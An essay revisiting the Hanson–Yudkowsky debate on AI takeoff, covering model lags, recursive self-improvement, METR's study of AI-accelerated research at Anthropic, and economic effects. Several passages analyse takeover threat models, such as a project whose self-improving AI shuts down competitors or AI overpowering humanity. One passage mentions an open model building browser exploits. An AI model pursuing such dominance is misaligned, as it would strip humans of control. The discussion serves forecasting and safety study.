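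Hanson argued that the first mover's advantage had shrunk over history mainly because information leaked to competitors. A reader objected at the time that Google had not published its method of ranking web pages, and that the investor James Simons kept his trading methods secret. AI developers have shared some of their methods and withheld others. The transformer came from a published paper, and OpenAI described GPT-3's size and training in detail, but it did not release the same information about GPT-4.

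In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky described two extreme cases (pp. 659–662). In the most local case, a few leading projects with incompatible designs keep their research secret, as hedge funds do, and one of them finds a basic improvement that the others lack. In the most global case, a great many similar AIs trade improvements, because each earns more by selling an innovation than by keeping it. He compared this to Stephen King selling a novel to hundreds of thousands of readers.

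The industry of 2026 has features of both the local and global cases. There are few leading projects, and they have become more secretive, but their designs are similar. They sell access to their models but keep the weights and many of their methods private. Yudkowsky leaned towards the local case, mainly because he expected self-improvement to be so powerful that the other factors would hardly matter. But open-source chess programs had improved faster by sharing their advances, and this helped persuade him that Hanson's global case was "not completely unthinkable" (p. 664).

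### A small group with deep insights

At Jane Street, Yudkowsky borrowed the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" for his scenario (p. 436). In it, a team much like the hopeful AI projects of the day finds some new deep insights, combines them with published ones, and works in its basement until it has an AI that can reprogram itself. Hanson compared this to a Bond villain's island, and to Captain Nemo, who invents submarines and undersea cities with a few companions. He added that many people have computers in their basements, so the winning team's machine would need an advantage over all of those too (p. 451).

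Yudkowsky doubted that size would help much. He believed that adding scientists to a field speeds it up very little, and he had wondered why a ten-person startup often seems about as innovative as a corporation of ten thousand (pp. 635–637). He cited a 1999 internet chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played a team that chose its moves by vote, with about 5,000 people voting on a typical move. The team played far better than its best members would have alone, but Kasparov still won.

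The post *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers* finds it puzzling that Yudkowsky expected an organisation as small as his own to have a good chance of beating Google or the US Department of Defense. It quotes his 2011 remark that what happens when governments try to develop AI "is nothing", though he allowed that this might change over the next few decades.

Large companies, far bigger than the team in the basement, now build the leading models. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, the 100,000 chips in a large training cluster cost $3 billion, not counting the buildings and the power supply. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at more than $65 billion.

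Small groups still have some of the large ideas, which is the best defence of Yudkowsky's forecast. Eight people wrote the paper that introduced the transformer, but they published the idea, and other companies used it most successfully. Magic's better methods let it cheaply match an existing open-weight model from a much larger developer, but it did not overtake the leaders. A small group might still find an idea that gives it the lead, although a large company that learned of the idea could apply it with far more hardware.

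In a list of disagreements with Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano mentioned two of Yudkowsky's predictions about how science works. He said that one, about physicists and the Higgs boson, was incorrect, and added that Yudkowsky had also expressed the view that real AI would probably come from a small group and not a large industry. One reader summarised the second as a failed prediction, but another replied that the word "incorrectly" applied only to the Higgs boson. The first reader agreed to describe it as evidence against Yudkowsky's judgment instead, but remained confident that Christiano had meant it that way.

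Christiano wrote that nine people taking over the world with AI looked "if anything even more improbable and crazy" than it had at the time of the debate. He also doubted that Yudkowsky had made enough precise predictions on the subject to be judged on them.

Christiano thought people were now asking a completely different question, namely whether a company worth $10 trillion could grow explosively to $300 trillion as it developed AI. Starting from such a large company makes a takeover by one project easier in one respect. In 2008 Hanson estimated that an AI able to take over the world would need to be about ten orders of magnitude more capable than one person, since there are nearly that many people (p. 401). A company that could run a million copies of an AI as capable as a person would already have covered six of those ten orders of magnitude.

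### How far apart the developers are

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many test results into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in October that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first with 169 points. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166. A smaller Google model had scored 157 in early September, so Google had closed most of its gap within about six weeks.

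Anthropic then took the lead with Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, which Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) scored at 174 in *The Epoch Brief*. A lead of five points is probably real, since Epoch was 99% confident that GPT-6 Astra was more capable than an earlier Claude model three points below it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives Epoch's estimate of the average gap between open and closed models as eight points, or about four months. At that rate, a five-point lead is about two and a half months.

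Open-weight models are easier to date, because anyone can test them once their weights are public. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached its score. On 3 December the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337 on an index designed for comparisons over time. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out in November, and it grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. It also doesn't predict when an open model will reach Fable 5.2's score of 368.

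Mozilla used a different measure, the length of the tasks that a model can complete about half the time, judged by how long a skilled person would need. It fitted trends to METR's data and found that open models were about 4.4 months behind. The task length for closed models doubled every 5.5 months, which gives:

ratio of task lengths = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time) = 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) = 1.74

The best closed models could therefore handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open models could. The doubling time for open models was only 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months.

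Forecasts of this kind have a poor record. In June, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended a similar trend and found that the gap would vanish on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days on a related index. Dborin himself distrusted the projection because the average lag over 18 separate tests had stayed almost flat. Cloutier and colleagues warn against using one set of tests for models of every period, since each test reflects the time when it was designed. Once the leading models have nearly solved a test, it leaves little room for a gap to show.

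The lag also depends on the subject. Barry applied Epoch's method to cybersecurity alone in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The best open model, GLM-5.3, scored 160, which put it between OpenAI's best models of March and April 2026. The leading models had reached 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best open model, on a general index | 93 days |
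| Raschka, December 2026 | Best American open model, on the same index | 177 days |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | about 4.4 months |
| Dborin, June 2026 | Average over 18 tests | just under 5 months |
| Barry, 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

Test scores may make open models look closer to the leading ones than they are in practical work. When Epoch gave six models eleven tasks from its staff's work, the open ones struggled even with well-defined tasks. But a model half a year behind can still do a great deal. In an Epoch experiment that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM-5.3 used security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. Such attacks had previously taken a lot of time and expertise, or special access to a leading model.

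### The United States and China

People often treat the lag of open models as China's lag because the best open models are Chinese. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, from Tom's Hardware, presents Mozilla's figure this way. By Raschka's measure, the best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was about three months behind the leading Chinese one. None of these estimates covers either country's private models.

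China is much further behind in hardware. Bogaart and colleagues report that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. New capacity has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the total grows at a similar rate, a sevenfold difference is worth a little over two years:

log 7.2 ÷ log 2.5 ≈ 2.2 years

Yet the best Chinese model was only about three months behind the best public American one. The comparison is rough, because many companies share the American chips and Chinese developers can rent chips abroad. But it suggests that published methods, distillation and more efficient training have made up for most of the chip shortage. This is good evidence for Hanson, who expected leaks and shared standards to keep a leader with more resources from getting far ahead.

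### Rivals that reach the same result

In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known conjecture in computer science about a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false values for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every choice takes 2^n steps. According to the hypothesis, no method could avoid exponential growth in the number of steps.

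OpenAI released its refutation on 26 October. Anthropic (2026) reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that one of its internal models had found the core of a fast method on 16 October with no human input. That was before OpenAI published, so the model did not copy OpenAI's proof. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

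The close timing is evidence that neither company was a year ahead in mathematics, since a company with that lead would probably have found the result long before the other. But the companies may be further apart than the timing suggests, because both try their newest models on the same famous problems and people notice when their results coincide.

In early December the two companies announced a second coincidence in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). While testing its unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and withheld their methods and the names of the algorithms. They did not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public.

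This case gives each man some support. Two companies had the ability, so neither could count on being the only one to use it. But they found the weaknesses with models that nobody else could use, and kept the methods from everyone else. Yudkowsky suggested in 2008 that competitors with similar values would be more willing to share information (p. 16 of Hanson and Yudkowsky). The two companies cooperated on the announcement, but this does not mean they would share the methods behind their models.

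### Models that stay inside the company

Each lag in the table starts on the day a closed model became public. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a company uses a model internally for four months before releasing it, and an open model matches it three months after the release, the real lag is seven months. If the company never releases the model, outsiders cannot measure the lag, and rivals have no outputs to train on.

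Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future leading models internal. By Hanson's reasoning, keeping them internal would increase the variation between competitors, because they would work longer before anyone compared their results.

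Anthropic has also acted to protect what it knows. In November, METR published a study of how quickly AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because that evidence could accelerate other developers. The company evidently believes that it knows things its rivals do not and that, as Hanson would expect, they could use the knowledge if they saw it.

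Axios described powerful private models at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so this kind of secrecy mainly separates the leading companies from everyone else. If two or three companies pulled far ahead together, neither forecast would fit well, because Yudkowsky expected a single system to win and Hanson expected growth to spread through the whole economy.

Such a world would, however, satisfy the motion that Yudkowsky defended at Jane Street, which was about the first movers' share and did not require a single winner. (Hanson (2011), in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, reports that the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. He thought this said little about him, because contrarians usually gain votes in such debates.)

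### Whether a lead of months is enough

The record so far favours Hanson. The leading companies are within a few months of each other, and the best open models are not far behind. Developers with far fewer chips have kept up fairly well, and when DeepMind jumped ahead in Go, others matched it within a year or two. No single project has yet left the rest of the world behind, despite years of fast progress and enormous spending.

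Yudkowsky's supporters can reply that his forecast was about what happens after an AI becomes able to greatly improve itself. On page 660 of Hanson and Yudkowsky, he imagines a project that is only seven days ahead when this happens. Its AI improves so much in those seven days that it can shut down its competitors or restrict their growth. If improvement is fast enough, one project could dominate the others even after a close race.

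Mozilla's formula shows how fast it would have to be. Suppose that a follower goes through the same improvements as the leader, but a fixed number of days later. The table shows how many times more capable the leader would be, if capability could be measured on a scale like task length:

| Capability doubles every | Leader 7 days ahead | Leader 93 days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 1.03 times | 1.5 times |
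| 30 days | 1.2 times | 8.6 times |
| 7 days | 2 times | about 10,000 times |
| 1 day | 128 times | about 10^28 times |

Growth would reach physical limits long before the last figure. A 93-day lead would make the leader a hundred times more capable only if capability doubled about every two weeks, which is roughly twelve times as fast as the trend Mozilla found for closed models.

The table is also a problem for Hanson, who expected the world economy to double at intervals of between a week and a month. If AI improved at that pace and followers still took three months to catch up, the leader would be between about nine and 10,000 times more capable. His forecast of fast but shared growth therefore requires catch-up time to shrink as progress speeds up.

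AI might speed up copying too. Followers can use it to work out a rival's methods, write the code and retrain their models. If everything became ten times faster, including copying, a lag of 93 days would shrink to about nine, and the leader would be no further ahead in capability than now. In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky gave a similar explanation for why the richest countries do not pull ever further ahead (p. 658). Their discoveries cross borders, and poorer countries can grow faster by importing them. He contrasted this with early humans, whose genetic improvements never reached chimpanzees.

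But some parts of catching up would be hard to speed up. A follower that needs more chips has to wait for factories and power stations, and its AI would be weaker than the leader's. If the leader kept its model and methods secret, followers might have little to copy. The outcome may also depend on policy. Yudkowsky thought that a project with enough money, computing power and good researchers might get ahead even if growth would otherwise be shared (p. 664).

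There is still little evidence on whether followers catch up faster as progress speeds up. Bogaart and colleagues report that leading models have improved faster since developers began adding reasoning in late 2024, but the average lag Dborin measured stayed just under five months. If the lag stays the same while progress accelerates, the difference in ability at any moment grows, and Yudkowsky's argument depends on such growth. Mozilla's trends suggest the gap is shrinking instead, since open models were improving faster than closed ones. All these figures describe public models, so they would miss a gap widening among unreleased models inside the companies.

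## The speed of progress and self-improvement

A three-month lead would become decisive only if AI progress became roughly twelve times faster. Yudkowsky expected AI to reach such speeds by improving its own design. AI now does much of the work of building new AI. In November 2026, an outside evaluator estimated that one leading company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. This speedup could be the beginning of what Yudkowsky described or a one-time gain from better tools.

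### The argument from recursion

The idea of self-improving AI is older than the debate. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine better than any person at all such activities could design still better machines. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

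Yudkowsky's 2008 argument relied on the difference between an improver and what it produces. Evolution produced human brains, and brains produced technology, but people did not use technology to redesign the brain. An AI that rewrites itself has no such fixed part, because every improvement is made to the same system that looks for the next one. He argued that this loop should either die out quickly or explode, because steady growth would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he thought unlikely.

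Hanson answered that economies already improve their own tools. Engineers design new computers on old ones, and steelworks use steel machinery. Such loops have raised output for centuries without letting one firm get far ahead of the others, and Hanson saw no reason for an AI's loop to behave differently. Yudkowsky replied that the economy's loop doesn't improve the human brain, which does the inventing. This is a real difference, but how much it matters depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find.

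### A model of the feedback

Economists often describe research with a formula like this one:

yearly gain in S = R^a × S^(1−b)

The proportional growth rate of software is R^a ÷ S^b, where S is the level of software and R is research effort. The exponent a measures how much extra effort helps, and b measures how much harder software becomes to improve as it gets better. If R stays the same and b is above zero, this rate falls as the software improves.

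Now suppose AI does all the research and doubling S also doubles R, for example because the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The growth rate becomes S^(a−b), so growth accelerates if a is larger than b. Each doubling takes 2^(b−a) times as long as the last. The table sets a to 1 and assumes the first doubling takes six months.

| b | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
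|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 81% | 0.9 months | 28 months |
| 1 | 100% | 6 months | 60 months |
| 1.3 | 123% | 39 months | 182 months |

Ten doublings multiply S by about a thousand. With b at 0.7, the formula gives infinite S after 32 months, though a real system would reach some physical limit first. The middle row shows the exact balance that Yudkowsky thought unlikely. He was right that it would be a coincidence, but growth can look steady for a long time in a loop close to balance. With b at 0.95, the tenth doubling would still take more than four months.

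Research also needs computing power for experiments, and the supply of chips cannot double overnight. If labour and computing power matter equally, as Cotra assumes, R is the square root of their product. With a fixed number of chips, doubling S then raises R by only 41%, and growth accelerates only if a/2 is larger than b. At a = 1 and b = 0.7, the values that earlier produced an explosion, each doubling would take about 15% longer than the last, so growth would slow.

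Companies keep buying chips, and better training methods reduce the compute that some experiments need, so the truth probably lies between these two cases. The formula also leaves out ownership, so it could describe a single project or an industry whose firms copy from one another. Even a strong feedback loop would therefore not settle the argument about locality.

### Rapid gains before any recursion

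AI became far more capable before it did much of its own research. Yudkowsky later acknowledged that "capabilities started scaling a whole lot without self-improvement" and called this the kind of weird surprise to expect from the future. By 2021 he had accepted that abilities might rise quickly well before anything like a foom. The Go programs had shown such a rise on a small scale.

The admission weakens Yudkowsky's original case more than he seems to allow. In 2008 he used recursion to explain why progress would be fast, why it would begin suddenly, and why one project would leave the rest behind. Scaling explains most of the speed so far, but it gives no reason to expect a sudden start or a single leader. Several companies can buy chips and text, and the gains arrive with each new model instead of after a critical point. Someone who expected rapid progress because of recursion was therefore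 right about the speed, but the main cause of that speed doesn't support locality.

Yudkowsky's argument about what happens after AI takes over AI research is still untested. The starting conditions would now be different, though, because the first AI able to do this research will probably belong to a company with thousands of staff and a very large supply of chips.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

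METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of whether that stage has begun. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

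The public part of the estimate relies on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025:

speed-up = yearly rise since October 2025 ÷ yearly rise before it = 1.9

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's older scores might be too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic had become about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

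METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, it would have been about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help. METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though researchers at the company saw early signs of this.

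Readers cannot check the attribution to AI, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR lacked unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. He still considers the central finding significant, partly because METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

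Anthropic's own estimates had been close to METR's for some time. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company said publicly in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

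In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and said it had not relied on observations of current ones.

### Other explanations for the speed-up

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks that Anthropic's unreleased models rule out the view that the company made one large jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. He considers that view defensible before METR's study, based on the public models alone. He also notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If METR is right, even people who follow the subject closely underestimated the speed-up.

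After METR's study came out, the blogger nostalgebraist proposed a different explanation on the running comment page *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). Anthropic might have got the same benefit from large-scale reasoning training as OpenAI, only a year later. OpenAI's models began improving roughly twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's models showed a similar change only in late 2025. Nobody had credited coding agents with OpenAI's change, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough.

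This fits the public scores well and would explain why the speed-up looks smaller when other developers are included. METR partly agrees, since it thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. A late gain from reasoning training should raise the pace only once, whereas if AI labour is the main cause, the pace should rise again as the models improve. A second clear acceleration at Anthropic would be hard to explain by reasoning training, which it had already adopted.

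### How much of the work AI does

Cotra estimated how much faster the researchers themselves must be working. Suppose that half of past progress came from growing compute and half from better methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total:

0.5 + (3 × 0.5) = 2

In Cotra's model, tripling the rate of new methods takes nine times as much labour, the top of her range of four to nine. She raises the figure to about ten because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. She describes the result as researchers living through ten days for every day outside. Staff have informally reported a similar figure, about twelve.

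This estimate depends heavily on the assumptions. If overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast, as in METR's comparison across developers, methods have to improve 1.8 times as fast and the same model requires only about three times as much labour.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives more direct evidence. In May 2026, Claude wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code without regard to quality. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

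The gap between eight times as much code and a doubling of progress is not surprising. When AI speeds up only part of a job, the rest limits the total:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of work left at the old speed + share sped up ÷ factor)

If coding takes half of a researcher's time and becomes eight times faster, the researcher becomes 1.8 times faster overall. Even instant coding would only make the researcher twice as fast. Anthropic has already run into this limit, because its staff could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it. To make researchers ten times faster, as Cotra estimates, AI would have to speed up at least 90% of their work.

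The company's experiments suggest which parts these are. It gives each new model the code for training a small AI and asks for a faster version that passes the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. These speedups depend on how inefficient the starting code is, so they do not show how much faster real models could be trained, but they are a fair way to compare the two models.

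In a less restricted test, Anthropic had a team of agents study how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak model's results and those of the stronger model trained on correct data. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and how to score it, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

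Claude's judgment is harder to measure. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had chosen badly, and another copy of Claude judged whether a model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. Mythos Preview's suggestions were judged better 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time.

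Salvaggio describes a less favourable experiment, in which AI agents worked on research questions from human papers that had been submitted to an AI conference but not yet published. The papers' authors graded the agents' work. The agents were good at engineering but failed at the research, because they kept following approaches that had plainly stopped working. Unlike the agents in Anthropic's supervision project, which had a score to improve, these agents had to decide for themselves what would answer the question.

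In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) argues that AI research has plenty of such scores. Developers can measure how well a model predicts text it has never seen, or how fast it learns a new video game, and a better learning method usually improves many measures at once. He accepts that current AI is lopsided, saying that GPT-6 can solve some of the most famous open problems in mathematics but cannot edit his videos. In his view, AI only has to become very good at AI research, and the general abilities will follow.

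Anthropic says most AI progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, while really new ideas come years apart. Hanson also thought progress came from many small improvements, and he took this as a reason to doubt that one project could leap ahead. But small, well-defined improvements are also the easiest kind of research to hand over to AI.

### Google's steady pace

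By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026), the safety report on its new model, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. AI was taking over some parts of the work, but people remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) adds that AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google's internal capability index had risen steadily, and the company attributed the new model's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment.

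About a month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at Google DeepMind, sounded more impressed. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). He used the term broadly to mean AI that helps build its successors.

Both statements could be true. If new methods become 30% harder to find and AI makes researchers 30% more productive, the pace stays the same, although it would have fallen without AI. The October report is better evidence about speed because it relies on measurements, while Kavukcuoglu gave no number. Google's result and METR's lower figure for all developers together suggest that a doubling was not yet typical of the industry.

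### Whether the feedback will grow stronger

Progress can be faster now without continuing to accelerate. Davidson separates the two possibilities by dividing the feedback loop into three steps: better models supply more research labour, that labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces better models. He has become much more optimistic about how strong the first step is, because a moderate gain in ability recently produced a large gain in useful labour. His views of the other two steps have changed less.

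Davidson concludes that AI will take over AI research sooner than he had thought, but that an explosion may or may not follow. Even without an explosion, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast. In the earlier model's terms, the recent evidence shows that R has risen a great deal, but it gives much less information about b, which determines whether the doublings get shorter.

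Two forecasters whom Patel interviewed in November for *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) disagree about the same uncertain question. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave a 10–20% chance that, within the next three years, AIs with a fixed supply of chips and roughly fixed data would improve their own software by many powers of ten, fitting perhaps ten years of progress into six months. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, put the chance above 50%. He thought it slightly more likely than not that AI research would become fully automated in 2027, and he expected weaknesses such as needing too much data to disappear fairly quickly after that.

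The next three years will test these forecasts, but an explosion would be stronger evidence than its absence. If Erdil's figure is 15% and Kokotajlo's is 55%, an explosion would favour Kokotajlo by almost four to one, while its absence would favour Erdil by only about two to one. Erdil expects much slower progress overall, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. Both men accept that software can improve software, but they disagree about how far the process can go before it needs more chips or new data. Hanson and Yudkowsky never settled that question either.

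### Weeks, hours or years

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris started a dispute about whether an old picture of AI moving quickly through the range of human ability had aged badly. One reader thought it was too early to say. In this reader's view, the best language models barely reasoned until December 2024, and eight months later two systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. If AI went beyond human understanding within another couple of years, the time it took to pass through the human range would look very short.

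Another participant countered by quoting Yudkowsky's 2008 definition of "fast", which was weeks or hours. Someone who had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute remembered an even stronger claim, that AI would go from being almost incapable of intellectual work to overpowering humanity within days, weeks or months. This person argued that many forecasts from Yudkowsky's circle made sense only if people there believed something like that.

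The two sides measure the speed of takeoff from different starting points. In 2008 Yudkowsky allowed programmers several years to bring an AI to the critical point, and expected a jump within weeks or hours only after that. The speed of progress before that point therefore neither refutes nor confirms his written forecast. If he also claimed that an AI able to do useful intellectual work would soon overpower people, that stronger claim has failed, because language models have done such work for years without overpowering anyone.

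Scott Alexander once gave a more vivid test. A takeoff is hard if an AI is as smart as a cow on 1 January and by 1 February has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and begun building a ring around the sun. There is no agreed way to compare a language model's intelligence with a cow's, but GPT-3 could already write passable prose in 2020. AI didn't prove the Riemann hypothesis until November 2026, more than six years later, and no one has begun building a ring around the sun, so this was not a hard takeoff by Alexander's test.

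Yudkowsky could cite his comment that a foom lasting two years would be fast enough, because two years is not very far from a week on a logarithmic scale. But on that scale, six years is no further from a month than two years is from a week. A standard this loose hardly separates him from Hanson, who expected the whole economy to enter its new mode of growth within a few years at most. They differ more clearly over whether a foom could take only a week or a month, which would leave a surprised world no time to copy or respond.

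A participant who reread part of Yudkowsky's 2021 exchange with Paul Christiano thought Christiano had done mildly better. Christiano had predicted more investment and revenue before human-level AI, and smoother progress in coding. But Yudkowsky won their bet about the mathematics olympiad. As with the olympiad, AI has often reached particular abilities sooner than expected, after years of visible and expensive preparation.

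### A foom from a different kind of AI

The researcher Steven Byrnes does not think language models can refute foom, because he does not expect them to become superintelligent. In 2025 he argued that superintelligence will come from a different kind of AI, after researchers develop new ideas about how AI can learn. He estimated that over 95% of people working on AI safety and governance expected a smooth path from language models to superintelligence. In his view, they were projecting the patterns of language models onto a technology that did not exist yet.

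This is a consistent position. If a new method learned as efficiently as a human brain, its inventors might need few chips and little time, and the years of expensive scaling would not be evidence about their case. The desktop claim from 2008 could still be true for the same reason. But if a theory excludes all current AI, current AI can't support it either, and there must be some other way to test it.

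One critic put the chance of an extreme form of fast takeoff at about 3%. In this scenario, a small team with less computing power than 32 Nvidia H100 chips takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. In two weeks, 32 of these chips could do only about 5% of the arithmetic used to train GPT-3, so the new method would have to be far more efficient. The critic saw about a 10% chance of a sudden advance, worth at least two years of ordinary progress, before AI can fully automate AI research.

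The critic also thought some evidence had already come in. Theories of gradual takeoff predicted huge investment in early AI, while Yudkowsky had expected little economic effect before takeoff. The critic counted the investment as about two-to-one evidence against a sudden takeoff. Someone who had given a sudden takeoff a 50% chance should then lower it to 33%, but someone who began at 90% should lower it only to 82%.

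Stronger tests are still to come. If systems based on language models fully automate AI research and go on to become superintelligent, Byrnes will have been wrong about which technology leads to superintelligence. If a new kind of AI appears but at first works badly, needs a lot of compute and improves over several years, he may have been right about the technology but wrong about foom. Another participant in the discussion expected the new AI to develop this way, with rather poor memory and lasting learning at first.

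The same participant proposed a test that could support Byrnes's view. If language models have not come close to automating AI research by about 2030 to 2032, when growth in compute must slow and readily available text runs short, a new approach would look much more necessary. The METR study counts somewhat against Byrnes, because AI based on language models already seems to be speeding up AI research. Even so, language models could help invent the technology that replaces them.

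### What the economy shows

Hanson's forecast also requires a much larger economic change than anyone has measured. He expected that the world economy would eventually take between a week and a month to double. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had so far raised US output by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effects of the accompanying stock market boom. He called the signs that AI had raised productivity "debatable and not large".

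An economy that doubled every month would grow by 0.3% in about three hours. Hanson's deadline was a century away and he expected the shift to come with little warning, so the small numbers do not refute him. They do show that AI can progress quickly for years without producing the growth he described, and that most of the early effect has come from spending on AI rather than from what AI produces.

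Anthropic expects practical delays even if AI learns to build its own successors. A more intelligent system still cannot find out in a weekend what a drug does over decades, and factories and laws take time to change. This is closer to Hanson's picture of a complicated economy than to Yudkowsky's scenario of an AI that soon obtains nanotechnology by mail order. Work inside AI companies could therefore speed up a great deal before the effect appears in national statistics.

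Steady progress in AI could produce an abrupt change in employment and output. As long as people have to check an AI's work, a task cannot cost less than the checking, however good the AI becomes. Once the AI is reliable enough for people to stop checking, that cost disappears almost at once.

Christiano counts a takeoff as gradual if world output doubles within four years before it first doubles within one. Such a takeoff would give some warning, since growth would first average about 19% a year for four years, compared with roughly 3% today. If growth instead jumped from ordinary rates to a doubling within a year, the economy would change as abruptly as Yudkowsky expected, although many firms might still share the gains.
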